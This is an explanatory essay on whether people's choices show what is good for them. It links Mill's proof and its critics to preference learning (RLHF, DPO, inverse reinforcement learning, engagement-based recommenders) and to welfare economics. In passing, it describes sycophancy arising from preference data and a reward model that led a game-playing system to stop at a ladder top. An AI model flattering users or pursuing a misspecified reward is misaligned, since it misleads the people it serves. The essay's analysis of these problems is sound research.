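# Inferring what is good for people from what they choose in AI preference learning

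## What did Mill infer from desire, and what could defeat the inference?

Preference learning trains AI systems on what people choose. In its most common form, people compare a system's two answers to the same request and pick the one they like better. Developers then adjust the system to write more answers like the ones people pick. Recommender systems, which select videos, posts or products for their users, learn in a similar way from clicks and viewing time. In both cases, developers treat people's choices as a guide to what is worth giving them. Long before, economists likewise inferred how a person ranks goods from what the person buys, and called this ranking the person's revealed preference.

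Inferring what is good for people from what they choose raises an old philosophical question. If someone wants or chooses a thing, does that give us any reason to think it is good for them? What is good for a person, or their welfare, is how well their life goes for them, whichever theory of this is correct. A desire is the state of wanting something, which may or may not lead to a choice, and a preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. People choose things that harm them and want things that disappoint them once they get them, so we can't assume that choice, desire and welfare coincide. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill nevertheless thought that desire was the only evidence of worth we could ever have. His paragraph on this, published in 1861, has been criticized ever since, but it is still useful for seeing what the inference assumes.

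### Mill's paragraph

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill argues that happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end, meaning for its own sake. He concedes early on that nobody can prove such a claim in the ordinary sense. We show that medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, but we have nothing further to cite when someone asks why health is good. The first premises of factual knowledge can't be proved this way either, but Mill thinks that for those we can appeal directly to the senses and to our awareness of our own minds. In Chapter IV, he asks which faculty we could appeal to in the same way to judge what is desirable as an end.

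The chapter's third paragraph gives desire as the answer. We can prove an object visible only by pointing to people who see it, and a sound audible only by pointing to people who hear it. Likewise the "sole evidence it is possible to produce that anything is desirable" lies, for Mill, in people's actually desiring it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The only proof that something is visible or audible is that people see or hear it.
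2. Desire stands to the desirable as sight stands to the visible and hearing to the audible.
3. So the only evidence that something is desirable as an end is that people desire it as an end.
4. Each person desires their own happiness as an end, so far as they believe they can attain it.
5. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.

The rest of the chapter defends a stronger thesis, that happiness is the only thing people desire for its own sake. Mill argues that money, fame and virtue, which look like exceptions, become parts of the happiness of people who have come to want them for their own sake. Anyone who wants to infer what is good for people from what they want needs step 3, whether or not they accept Mill's psychology.

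### Moore's objection and the reply to it

G. E. Moore attacked step 2 in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means "what ought to be desired or deserves to be desired", just as "detestable" describes what we ought to detest, not what we are able to detest. The fact that people desire a thing proves that they can desire it, but not that it deserves their desire. On Moore's account, Mill moved from the first claim to the second by relying on the ambiguity of the ending "-able". Moore called this an instance of the naturalistic fallacy, his name for the mistake of defining "good" in terms of some natural fact, in this case the fact that people desire something.

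Moore also argued that if "good" simply meant "desired", nobody could have a bad desire. People obviously do have bad desires, and Mill himself writes of better and nobler objects of desire. Moore added that Mill takes great trouble to find motives for doing what is good, which would be unnecessary if the good were by definition whatever already moves us.

The verdict against Mill lasted, and Feldblyum (2024), in *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered*, quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that "universal execration" had justly fallen on Mill's view. Moore was one of many critics, however, and their complaints differed. Alican (2022), in *Mill's Principle of Utility*, starts the history of the criticism with John Grote and sorts the charges into three alleged fallacies. Moore's paragraph contains two of them, the equivocation on "desirable" and the naturalistic fallacy. Henry Sidgwick,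 Mill's younger contemporary and a fellow utilitarian, examined Mill's proof directly in *Methods of Ethics*. He granted the step from "desired" to "desirable" for the sake of argument and objected mainly to what Mill went on to say about the happiness of everyone together. He also denied that people desire only pleasure.

Moore's point about the word is correct, but it damages Mill only if he thought that "desirable" meant "desired". Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, argues that he did not. Sayre-McCord takes Mill to think of value and desire much as we might think of colour and sight. Our capacity to see gives us both our concept of red and our evidence that a particular thing is red, but redness is not the experience of seeing red. On this reading, to desire something is to see it as good, and its looking good is evidence that it is good, just as a tomato's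 looking red is evidence that it is red.

Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, has collected scattered suggestions of this sort into one argument. The "guise of the good" is the doctrine that whatever we desire appears good to us in some way. With its help step 3 becomes a short argument of its own:

1. If we desire something, it appears desirable to us.
2. We do desire it, so it appears desirable to us.
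3. The way things appear is normally some evidence, though defeasible evidence, of the way they are.
4. So our desiring it gives us defeasible evidence that it is desirable.

"Defeasible" means that further facts can take the support away. Orsi points out that this interpretation fits Mill's text awkwardly, since Mill's comparison is with "visible", not "red", and to see a thing is hardly for it to appear *visible*. Orsi therefore reads "visible" as "really there to be seen". On that reading, Mill infers what is real from what appears real in sight, and what is worth having from what appears worth having in desire.

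Mill never states the guise of the good, but the doctrine, or a slightly weaker version of it, follows from two claims he does make. He writes that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact", and he equates thinking a thing pleasant with thinking it desirable. The version may be weaker because elsewhere he describes desire as containing a push towards action as well as a pleasant idea. Seeing a thing as good in this way is not the same as judging it good on reflection. Someone who takes a second helping against their better judgement finds the food attractive at that moment while still believing that they ought to stop, just as a stick in water looks bent to a person who knows it is straight.

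This seems the best reading available, and it easily answers Moore's question about bad desires. Bad desires exist, as optical illusions do. But the reading has problems, two of which Orsi admits. The first is that the argument no longer proves anything, since counter-evidence may turn up at any time. The second concerns Mill's claim that desire is the sole evidence of what is good. Suppose that nobody felt the least aversion to destroying trees for fun. Orsi asks whether there could then be no other evidence that destroying them is undesirable, and does not defend Mill's claim. The comparison with the senses gives no reason to accept it either. A reader may therefore accept that desire is evidence of what is good and reject Mill's view that it is the only evidence.

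A third drawback is that philosophers dispute the guise of the good. Some hold that people can want something without its appearing good to them in any respect. Sayre-McCord is sympathetic to Mill's proof but does not fully support it, because he doubts the psychology it depends on.

### Sign or substance

The sentence "people's desires show what is good for them" can mean two different things. The *evidential claim* is that desiring or choosing a thing is a fallible sign that it is good for the person, just as a high thermometer reading is a sign of a fever but can be wrong if the thermometer is faulty. The *constitutive claim* is that being well off consists in getting what one desires, just as winning a football match consists in scoring more goals than the other side.

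The Mill scholar Henry West states the evidential reading in a sentence: "Desire is evidence of desirability, but does not confer desirability". Boone (2025) quotes it with approval in *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good*, and goes further than most by treating desire as a faculty of moral perception, which can err and which we correct as we do a hasty glance, by looking again. For Mill, a person's good consists in pleasure and freedom from pain, so desire can only be a sign of it. Feldblyum discusses one interpretation that makes this distinction less clear, because it takes literally Mill's claim that "pleasant" and "desirable" name the same thing. If a pleasure just is an experience we want more of for its own sake, then wanting is part of the good itself. Even then, we want the experience while we are having it, which is much narrower than wanting whatever we pursue.

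Moore's objection is strong against anyone who holds that "good" means "desired". It is much weaker against the claim that desire is evidence of what is good, because it establishes only that the evidence is distinct from what it is evidence of, which defenders of that claim must already accept.

If we treat desire as evidence, we can ask what would weaken that evidence in a particular case. Epistemologists call a fact that removes or reduces the support for a conclusion a *defeater*, and they distinguish two kinds. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the evidence is unreliable in this case. For example, if a wall looks red and we then notice a red lamp shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so. A *rebutting* defeater is separate evidence that the conclusion is false. For example, a jacket may look black in a photograph,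 but its owner, who is wearing it, tells us that it is navy blue.

On Feldblyum's reading, Mill accepts a claim about value only while no defeater has come to light. Feldblyum gives an example of an undercutting defeater. Suppose I think Justin Bieber is a mediocre singer, then discover by honest reflection that my opinion comes entirely from jealousy. I have lost my reason for thinking him mediocre, but he may still be mediocre. Rebutting evidence works differently because, as Sayre-McCord notes, a desire still carries some weight against contrary evidence. Someone who finds that an undercutting defeater affects a set of choices should give those choices little or no weight, but should not conclude that the opposite options would have been better. Someone with rebutting evidence has to weigh it against the choices, and may end up on either side.

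### Mill's own defeater

Mill himself supplies an undercutting defeater later in the same chapter. He is answering the objection that people of settled virtue carry out their purposes without thinking of pleasure, which seems to count against his thesis that all desire aims at pleasure. He accepts that they do this and explains it by distinguishing will, which is active, from desire, which is a "state of passive sensibility". Will grows out of desire but can become independent of it through habit. We usually will a thing because we desire it, but when the purpose is habitual, he says, "we often desire it only because we will it".

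Mill then describes three forms this can take. Sometimes people act from habit and notice only afterwards. Sometimes they act consciously, but from a habit that opposes their deliberate preference, as in people who have contracted "habits of vicious or hurtful indulgence". And sometimes the habit serves what the person intends on the whole, as it does in someone reliably honest. A few lines later he concludes, "That which is the result of habit affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". He was explaining why a virtuous person's fixed will to do right is valuable as a means, because other people can rely on it, and not valuable in itself. But the principle is general, and it also applies to the harmful habits he had just mentioned. It has the form of an undercutting defeater, because Mill claims only that people's doing something from habit is no reason to think it good, not that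 it is bad for them.

In *A System of Logic*, Mill describes people who go on desiring an activity after they have ceased to find any pleasure in it, and perhaps to expect any. Orsi imagines someone for whom sport has become joyless in this way. If the thought of giving it up still hurts, the activity keeps some appearance of good. If even that has gone, Orsi accepts that the guise of the good does not cover the desire, which is by then little more than a by-product of habit. On the appearance reading, such a desire is no evidence that the activity is good, because the inference from desire to good depends on the activity looking good to the person, and it no longer does.

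Mill gives a rebutting case in chapter II, in which people's choices conflict with their own judgement. They often choose the nearer good from "infirmity of character", he writes, and pursue indulgences that injure their health while perfectly aware that health is the greater good. He adds that many people take to inferior pleasures because they have no access to higher ones or can no longer enjoy them, an early version of what later writers call adaptive desire.

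### From choice to desire to good

Mill's argument starts from desire, but preference learning starts from choice, so it needs two inferences. When someone picks A over B, we infer that they wanted A more, and from that we infer that A was better for them.

The inference from choice to desire can fail while the inference from desire to good holds, and vice versa. The inference from choice to desire fails when a person keeps up a habit after losing the desire behind it, or presses the wrong button. Mill also discusses people who look over a precipice and feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off. He attributes the impulse to a "fixed idea" that can cause an action the person dreads. Orsi, who takes up the example, argues that no desire is involved. The inference from desire to good fails when someone really wants something that is not good for them.

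Errors in the two links add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that people pick the option they want more nine times in ten, and that this option is the better one for them eight times in ten. If the errors are independent, both links hold in 72 choices out of every 100. In another two, the errors cancel and the person gets the better option by luck. An observer who infers welfare directly from choices is then wrong about a quarter of the time, even though each link seems fairly reliable by itself. The errors may also not be independent, since one habit can cause both.

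On Sayre-McCord's account, a person who desires something has evidence that it is good because it looks good to them, not because the experience of desiring it took place. Orsi adds that only the person to whom the thing appears good has this evidence. Developers with a record of choices know at most that something probably looked good to somebody. To infer anything about that person's welfare, they need the further premise that the person is a fair judge of such things in circumstances like these. Mill could leave that premise out because he was inviting readers to consult their own desires.

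The outsider must also know what kind of desire it was. Before relating desire to a person's good, Sidgwick first set aside what people want only as a means and what they want for the sake of others. A parent who gives up a holiday to pay a child's school fees has chosen what they wanted most, and may well have done the right thing, but the choice is poor evidence that paying the fees made the parent's own life go better.

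### Who raised which objection

Addiction, false belief and adapted desire are now the standard reasons for doubting that people's wants match their welfare. Moore, an early critic of Mill's proof, did not raise them against it. In his paragraph he mentions bad desires in general, but not how people come to have them. Sidgwick came much closer, but in that discussion he was criticizing Thomas Hobbes and the "many since Hobbes" who called good whatever a man desires.

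Sidgwick observed that people desire champagne that they know will disagree with them, or revenge when their interest lies in making peace, because they foresee the bad effects but don't feel them in advance. A desired thing may also disappoint them once they have it. He concluded that what we desire is only "apparent good", and proposed that the desirable is what a person would desire, if they judged it attainable, given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. He also saw a problem with judging a whole course of conduct by whether the person later regrets it. Some conduct changes people's desires so that they want their lesser good more than their greater good, and if the change is permanent, they will never regret it.

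The modern forms of these objections come from a twentieth-century debate, which was mainly about theories defining or measuring welfare by satisfied desire rather than about Mill's paragraph. Richard Brandt and James Griffin asked which desires would survive full information, and built their own accounts of welfare on the answer. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that creates a daily craving and gives no pleasure. Jon Elster and Amartya Sen wrote about people who have come to want less because their circumstances offer little.

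A single example counts for less against the evidential claim than against the constitutive one. One addict who is no better off for satisfying each craving is a counterexample to the constitutive claim, at least in its plain form, and its defenders must either amend it or explain the case away. The same addict does not refute the evidential claim, just as one mirage does not show that eyesight is worthless. To undermine the evidential claim, a critic would have to show that such cases are common among the choices in question, or that an observer cannot tell them from the rest.

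## How does preference learning turn choices into a measure of value?

A training algorithm needs a number to increase, so developers need a rule for converting records of people's choices into numbers. Most methods assume that these choices reflect hidden scores, and estimate the scores that would best explain them.

### Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning

Revealed preference dates from 1938, when the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, without reference to buyers' satisfaction. If a shopper buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they have revealed a preference for A. The theory requires only consistency: the same shopper should not buy B on another day when A is also within their budget. The resulting ranking summarizes purchases but does not imply that the shopper enjoyed A more or that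 A made their life go better. An economist who uses it to judge whether a policy leaves people better off is also assuming that people are better off with what they choose.

Later theorists showed that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, they can be represented by assigning each outcome a single number, called its utility. Machine learning adopted both ideas, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but used them differently. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts economists, who mostly estimate people's objectives to understand the world, with engineers, who take an objective as given and work out how to act on it. Because preference learning does both, a mistaken ranking that would produce a bad forecast in a demand model changes what people receive from a preference-trained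 system.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, is the most direct descendant of revealed preference in AI. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, meaning a number for how good each situation or action is, and the system learns by trial and error to maximize it. IRL instead starts from a record of what someone did and searches for a reward that would make those actions the best ones available. If a driver regularly takes a slow road when a motorway would be quicker, IRL might infer a reward that penalizes motorways more heavily than lost time.

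Many reward functions fit any such record, including one that gives zero to everything, so Ng and Russell favoured those under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Later versions assume that people choose better options more often, rather than always choosing the best one. An adjustable parameter sets how reliably they do so, from choosing at random to never making a mistake.

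### Learning from comparisons

IRL needs someone to demonstrate the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead, to teach behaviour that people can recognize but not perform, such as controlling a robot body with many joints. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a system playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. They said which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them.

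A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to give the behaviour scores that predicted the contractors' answers. Meanwhile, the system learned to maximise the predicted score, and the contractors compared clips of its new attempts. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. This method is the origin of modern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

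Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons between its answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process. Developers also train on example answers, and on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Lambert says preference training is largely about style and other qualities that people notice but find hard to specify.

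To fit the reward model, developers need a *choice model*, a formula that says how likely people are to pick one option over another given the two scores. The usual one dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

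### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people compare answers A and B to the same request, and 80 choose A. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the observed choices are as probable as possible. Developers measure the misfit by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to each choice. If the scores predict 50% for A, the misfit is 0.69. At 95% it is still 0.64, because the formula gave a probability of only 5% to each of the 20 choices of B, and this raises the average. The misfit is lowest, at 0.50, when the prediction is 80%. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that, in general, training moves the predicted win rates towards the win rates in the data. A prediction of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the formula turns into a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, between the two scores.

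The language model then trains on these scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving one high-scoring answer every time. They also give the exact solution that the training aims at, which for two answers comes to this:

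new odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((rA − rB) / penalty weight)

Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and the penalty weight is 0.5. Dividing 1.39 by 0.5 doubles it, and doubling the logarithm of the odds squares the odds, so the trained model produces A over B by 16 to 1. It produces B only about one time in 17, although one person in five preferred B. A weight of 1 would have given 4 to 1, the same odds as in the human choices, and a weight of 0.25 would have given 256 to 1. Training from even odds exaggerates the majority's preference whenever the weight is below 1.

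This calculation does not depend on why people chose A. The request might, for example, come with a business plan that leaves out the cost of staff. In one case, A explains the omission clearly and B buries it in jargon. In another, A calls the plan brilliant and B points out the omission. If 80 out of 100 people choose A in each case, the gap is 1.39 and the trained odds are 16 to 1 in both. Developers know about this danger, and Lambert lists sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted, among the biases that enter through preference data. Lambert adds that it often reflects human weaknesses that the instructions to raters do not anticipate.

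The scores also lack a zero point. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a request changes neither the predicted choices nor the trained model. The scores can therefore show that answer A did better than answer B, but not that A was good. Lambert makes the same point about the data, where the chosen answer is only the best of those offered and sometimes all of them are wrong.

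The size of a gap measures how reliably people pick one answer over the other, not how much is at stake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 99% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, while only 60% prefer an answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction to one that doesn't. The gap is then 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 0.4 for the warning.

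### What the choice model assumes about people

The formula is a hypothesis about how people choose, and a different hypothesis gives different scores for the same choices. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. Under that assumption, 5 of the 80 votes for A and 5 of the 20 votes for B are random. The remaining 90 votes split 75 to 15, so the score gap rises from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 5 (1.61). With the same penalty weight of 0.5, the trained odds become 25 to 1 instead of 16 to 1.

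*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the formula also requires preferences to fit on a single scale. If 80% choose A over B and 80% choose B over C, the formula adds the two score gaps and predicts that 94% will choose A over C. If most people choose C over A instead, no set of scores can fit all three results.

When people compare clips of behaviour, developers must also decide how to score each clip. The standard approach adds up the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this fails. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so summed reward favours the first clip, yet most people would presumably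 prefer the second. Knox and colleagues proposed that people's preferences depend on how far each decision in a clip falls short of the best one available. This model predicted people's choices in a simple grid-world task better than summed reward did. The difference matters less for most language-model training, where people compare single answers.

Mill's claim is about what people desire as an end. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that people's choices mix what they want for its own sake with what they want as a step towards something else. Van Roy's example comes from experiments by Christiano and colleagues with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model, trained on people's comparisons, rewarded being at the top of the ladder, and the system trained with it stopped there. Sidgwick had set aside desires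 for mere means, but the standard fitting procedure does not separate them from desires for ends.

Researchers have also tried to change how people choose instead of changing the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) held the underlying reward fixed and tested whether they could get people to choose the way an algorithm assumes. Training people worked, and in some settings so did rewording the question. Citing earlier work, they suggest that RLHF judgements resemble survey answers more than observations of stable preferences. If so, a score depends partly on how the question was asked.

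### Direct preference optimization and engagement

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. The solution above gives the probabilities the trained model should have, given the scores. They rearranged it to give the scores in terms of how far the model has moved from its starting point. They then put that expression into the choice model and trained the language model directly on the comparisons.

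In the running example, training adjusts the odds of A until 0.5 times the logarithm of their change equals ln 4, which again gives 16 to 1. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), saves a great deal of computation but does not change how choices relate to value. The language model's own shift towards A now serves as the score, so no separate scoring model is needed.

Recommender systems derive a measure of value from engagement, meaning measured use of a service, such as clicks, session length and return visits. Users don't have to compare items. A typical system predicts how each user will respond to each available item and ranks the items by that prediction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many papers treat the items people are most likely to engage with as the ones they find most rewarding.

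Which items rank highest depends on the measure. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of clicking on one video, which they would watch for 4 minutes, and a 10% chance of clicking on another, which they would watch for 15. A system that ranks by clicks puts the first video on top. One that ranks by expected viewing time puts the second on top, because its expected viewing time is 1.5 minutes and the first video's is 1.2. The user's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the company has decided which part of it counts as a preference.

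### Is this Mill's inference?

The closest counterpart in AI to Mill's claim about "sole evidence" comes from Stuart Russell, the co-inventor of IRL. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed three principles for building AI systems, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first two are that the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, and that it begins uncertain what they are. The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

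Under each of the two claims, inquiry has to end with one particular kind of evidence, even though that evidence is fallible. Russell's machine holds a range of hypotheses about what a person wants and revises them as the person acts. Those actions can include deliberately teaching the machine, so the principle covers more than clicks or purchases.

However, Mill infers what is desirable, while Russell infers what people prefer. Russell then uses his first principle to get from people's preferences to what the machine should do. He adopts that principle as a design goal and doesn't infer it from behaviour. A person could accept the goal without believing that preferences show what is good for anyone. They might simply think that people have a right to run their own lives, even badly, and Russell himself writes that "we are entitled to pursue our own objectives".

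Whether preference learning repeats Mill's inference therefore depends on what someone takes the score to mean, and there are at least three possibilities.

*Predicting choices.* Christiano and colleagues say that we can interpret their reward model as a "preference-predictor", and they held back some comparisons to check its predictions. If the model is used to predict choices, a high score for the flattering answer to the business plan is correct, because people did choose that answer. A company may have good commercial reasons to maximize predicted choices, whether or not it believes they benefit its users, because clicks bring in advertising revenue.

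*Tracking preferences.* Here the score stands for what people want, and their choices are imperfect signs of it. The flattering answer's high score is now a mistake if the users wanted an honest assessment and mistook praise for one, but not if they wanted praise. This use requires an accurate choice model and preferences that exist to be tracked. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists the assumptions that reward models inherit from philosophy, economics and psychology, and the first is that human preferences exist. A post on IRL, *What is ambitious value learning?*, shows how much predicting and tracking can differ. Much IRL research aims to imitate people, which at best matches their performance. The ambitious version tries to learn "what humans care about" so that a system can serve it better than people could themselves, which requires separating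 what they want from their mistakes.

When the score is used to measure how good an answer is for the person, the flattering answer's high score is a mistake whenever the praise leaves people worse off, even if praise was exactly what they wanted.

Only the last of these repeats Mill's argument. It needs both of the links described earlier, from choice to desire and from desire to good. Tracking preferences needs only the first, and predicting choices needs neither. Because the same number can serve all three uses, a developer can move between them without noticing. For example, a developer might test a reward model by how well it predicts new choices, train a product to maximize its scores, and then cite the higher scores as proof that the product now serves people better, even though the test supports only the claim that the model predicts choices well.

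### Where the comparison with Mill breaks down

Even when people treat a score as a measure of what is good, the choices behind it often differ from the desires Mill had in mind.

Mill was writing about people who desire things for themselves. The contractors in the 2017 experiments worked from a one- or two-sentence description of the task and had no personal stake in whether a simulated robot did a backflip. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models, under long, detailed instructions that buyers and data companies agree on in advance. Lambert lists as an open question whether these workers follow the instructions or their own values. A rater who picks answer A because the guidelines favour short answers is judging A by those guidelines, which doesn't show that they want A. That judgment may be worth more than a desire if the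 rater is competent and the guidelines are good. We should assess it as we would an expert's report, by asking about the rater's training, care and incentives.

Some data does come from people choosing for themselves. Chatbots sometimes show users two answers and ask which is better, or offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though companies may use this feedback only to evaluate their models. Engagement data is even closer to Mill's case, because users are spending their own time, but it lacks whatever protection a rater's guidelines provide.

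Many developers do not aim at welfare. One of the papers that brought RLHF to language models, by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022, is titled *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. If the goal is to do what the user asked, an answer succeeds if it does that. A person who asks for a persuasive letter of resignation may be making a terrible mistake, but a model that writes a good letter has still met the goal. Developers with this aim infer nothing about what is good for the user unless they also claim that following instructions makes people better off.

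A reward model may also learn from judgements that no human made. Lambert describes the growing use of AI feedback, in which one model compares the answers of another, and says that outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI data in the latest models. In one version, *Constitutional AI*, people write principles and an AI judges how well each answer meets them. An AI judge trained on human writing and human ratings may carry some indirect information about what people want, but its errors become errors in the score. For tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics, the score may involve no preference at all.

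### What alignment researchers assume

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a loose group of assumptions about preferences dominates AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They call the approach *preferentist*, a term they borrow from the philosophy of welfare, and describe it in four theses:

1. Human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
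2. Rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI system aligned with several people should maximize the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Thesis 1 supports the step from choices to preferences. Thesis 3 is about what to do with the preferences, and it has the same place here that "desirable" has in Mill's argument. Yet none of the four theses includes the claim that satisfying people's preferences is good for them. A developer can hold thesis 3 because they believe that claim, or because they think an assistant should do as its user wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four theses in their general form and would align AI systems with standards suited to the systems' social roles, such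 as the role of an assistant. They say that most approaches assume at least two of the theses, and that IRL, RLHF and DPO all represent preferences by a reward or utility function.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out how common such assumptions are. They began with four highly cited papers, including those by Christiano and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. After sorting these by citation count and discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, they kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as preferences or principles.

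By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described their concept of values. Preferences served as a proxy for values in 82%, while 9% based values on principles. Some form of utility maximization appeared in 87%, and 91% did not specify which group of people's values they referred to.

The choice of papers makes these results more likely. All four starting papers concern training from human feedback or preferences, so papers that cite them will tend to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues say that the figure for utility maximization is unsurprising because RLHF has it built in. Some questions were also hard to answer consistently. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but the average score for agreement beyond chance was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.47 for the question about preferences versus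 principles. Such scores tend to be low when most papers get the same answer, but the 79% is still a rough figure.

The counts describe one influential part of alignment research up to 2024, and they do not show that 82% of the papers repeat Mill's inference. Researchers may use preferences in place of values because they want to predict choices or build a system that follows instructions. Most of these papers do not define "values", so a reader often cannot tell whether a reward score is meant to predict what people will pick, record what they want, or measure what is good for them.

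## When is a choice evidence of what is good for the chooser?

A developer who treats reward scores as a measure of what is good for people needs to know which choices are evidence of what is good for the chooser. Economists have faced the same problem for much longer, because governments use cost-benefit analysis to compare policies. Analysts estimate how much people would pay for benefits such as cleaner air or a shorter commute. They treat these amounts as evidence of people's preferences and measure welfare by how far a policy satisfies those preferences.

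### Hausman and McPherson's conditions

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) accept that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences. People often care about things besides their own interests, and false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for them. But Hausman and McPherson still defend economists' use of preferences to measure welfare, because preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for people when those people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them. This view is close to the evidential reading of Mill, but adds these two conditions.

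Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, draws on Hausman's later work to set out three conditions:

1. The chooser has true beliefs about the available options.
2. The chooser is a competent judge of what is good for them.
3. The chooser is aiming at their own good.

Hersch imagines a woman with a drink that contains arsenic. If all three conditions hold, she doesn't drink it. Otherwise, she might drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic is, or because she is in such distress that she wrongly thinks death would be good for her. She might also drink it because it is the only way to convince the authorities that the same poison is in the water supply of millions of people. An observer would see the same act in all three cases, but she understands what she is doing to herself only in the last.

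This account is attractive because it lets us use choices as evidence of welfare without first settling what welfare is. Hedonists, who think welfare consists in pleasure, and people who think it also includes friendship or knowledge can agree that a sensible adult choosing lunch probably knows which one will suit them.

### Can anyone check the conditions?

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that the defence is incomplete until someone shows that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are in some other sense the best evidence we have. These standards differ, because the best evidence we have may still be too unreliable to act on.

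We would need an independent way to tell what is good for people to measure how often they judge it correctly, and Hausman and McPherson want to do without a theory that would provide one. Hausman relies instead on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. We can use these to check people's choices in easy cases, but as Hersch points out, we have little need to consult choices in those cases. We need choices as evidence for questions that no platitude settles, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, or whether the state should require people to have health insurance. The analyst therefore has to assume that people who choose well where the platitudes apply also choose well in similar cases that the platitudes don't cover.

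Hersch is willing to grant that assumption. His main objection is that the same reasoning supports rival measures equally well. Platitudes also suggest that people usually know how satisfied they are with their lives, so life-satisfaction surveys pass the test about as often as choices do. (They can fail it too, as when people in one experiment who had just found a dime on a photocopier reported being much happier with their lives as a whole.) When surveys and choices disagree, Hausman's account gives no reason to believe one over the other.

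One of Hersch's examples comes from a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. Patients' later evaluations of the procedure had almost no correlation with how long it lasted (0.03), but a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients may therefore prefer a longer procedure that ends gently, even if it involves more pain in total. To say whether their preferences or the total pain gives the right ranking, we need a view about whether a painful minute that a patient barely remembers still counts.

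Other philosophers think economists should not have retreated to the evidential claim. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that welfare consists in satisfying *informed* preferences, the ones people can form with accurate information and considered judgement about their options. These preferences must also be reasonably consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theory is more modest than one that appeals to what people would want with complete information and unlimited mental powers. Critics of that theory doubt that the preferences of such a different being could determine what is good for an ordinary person.

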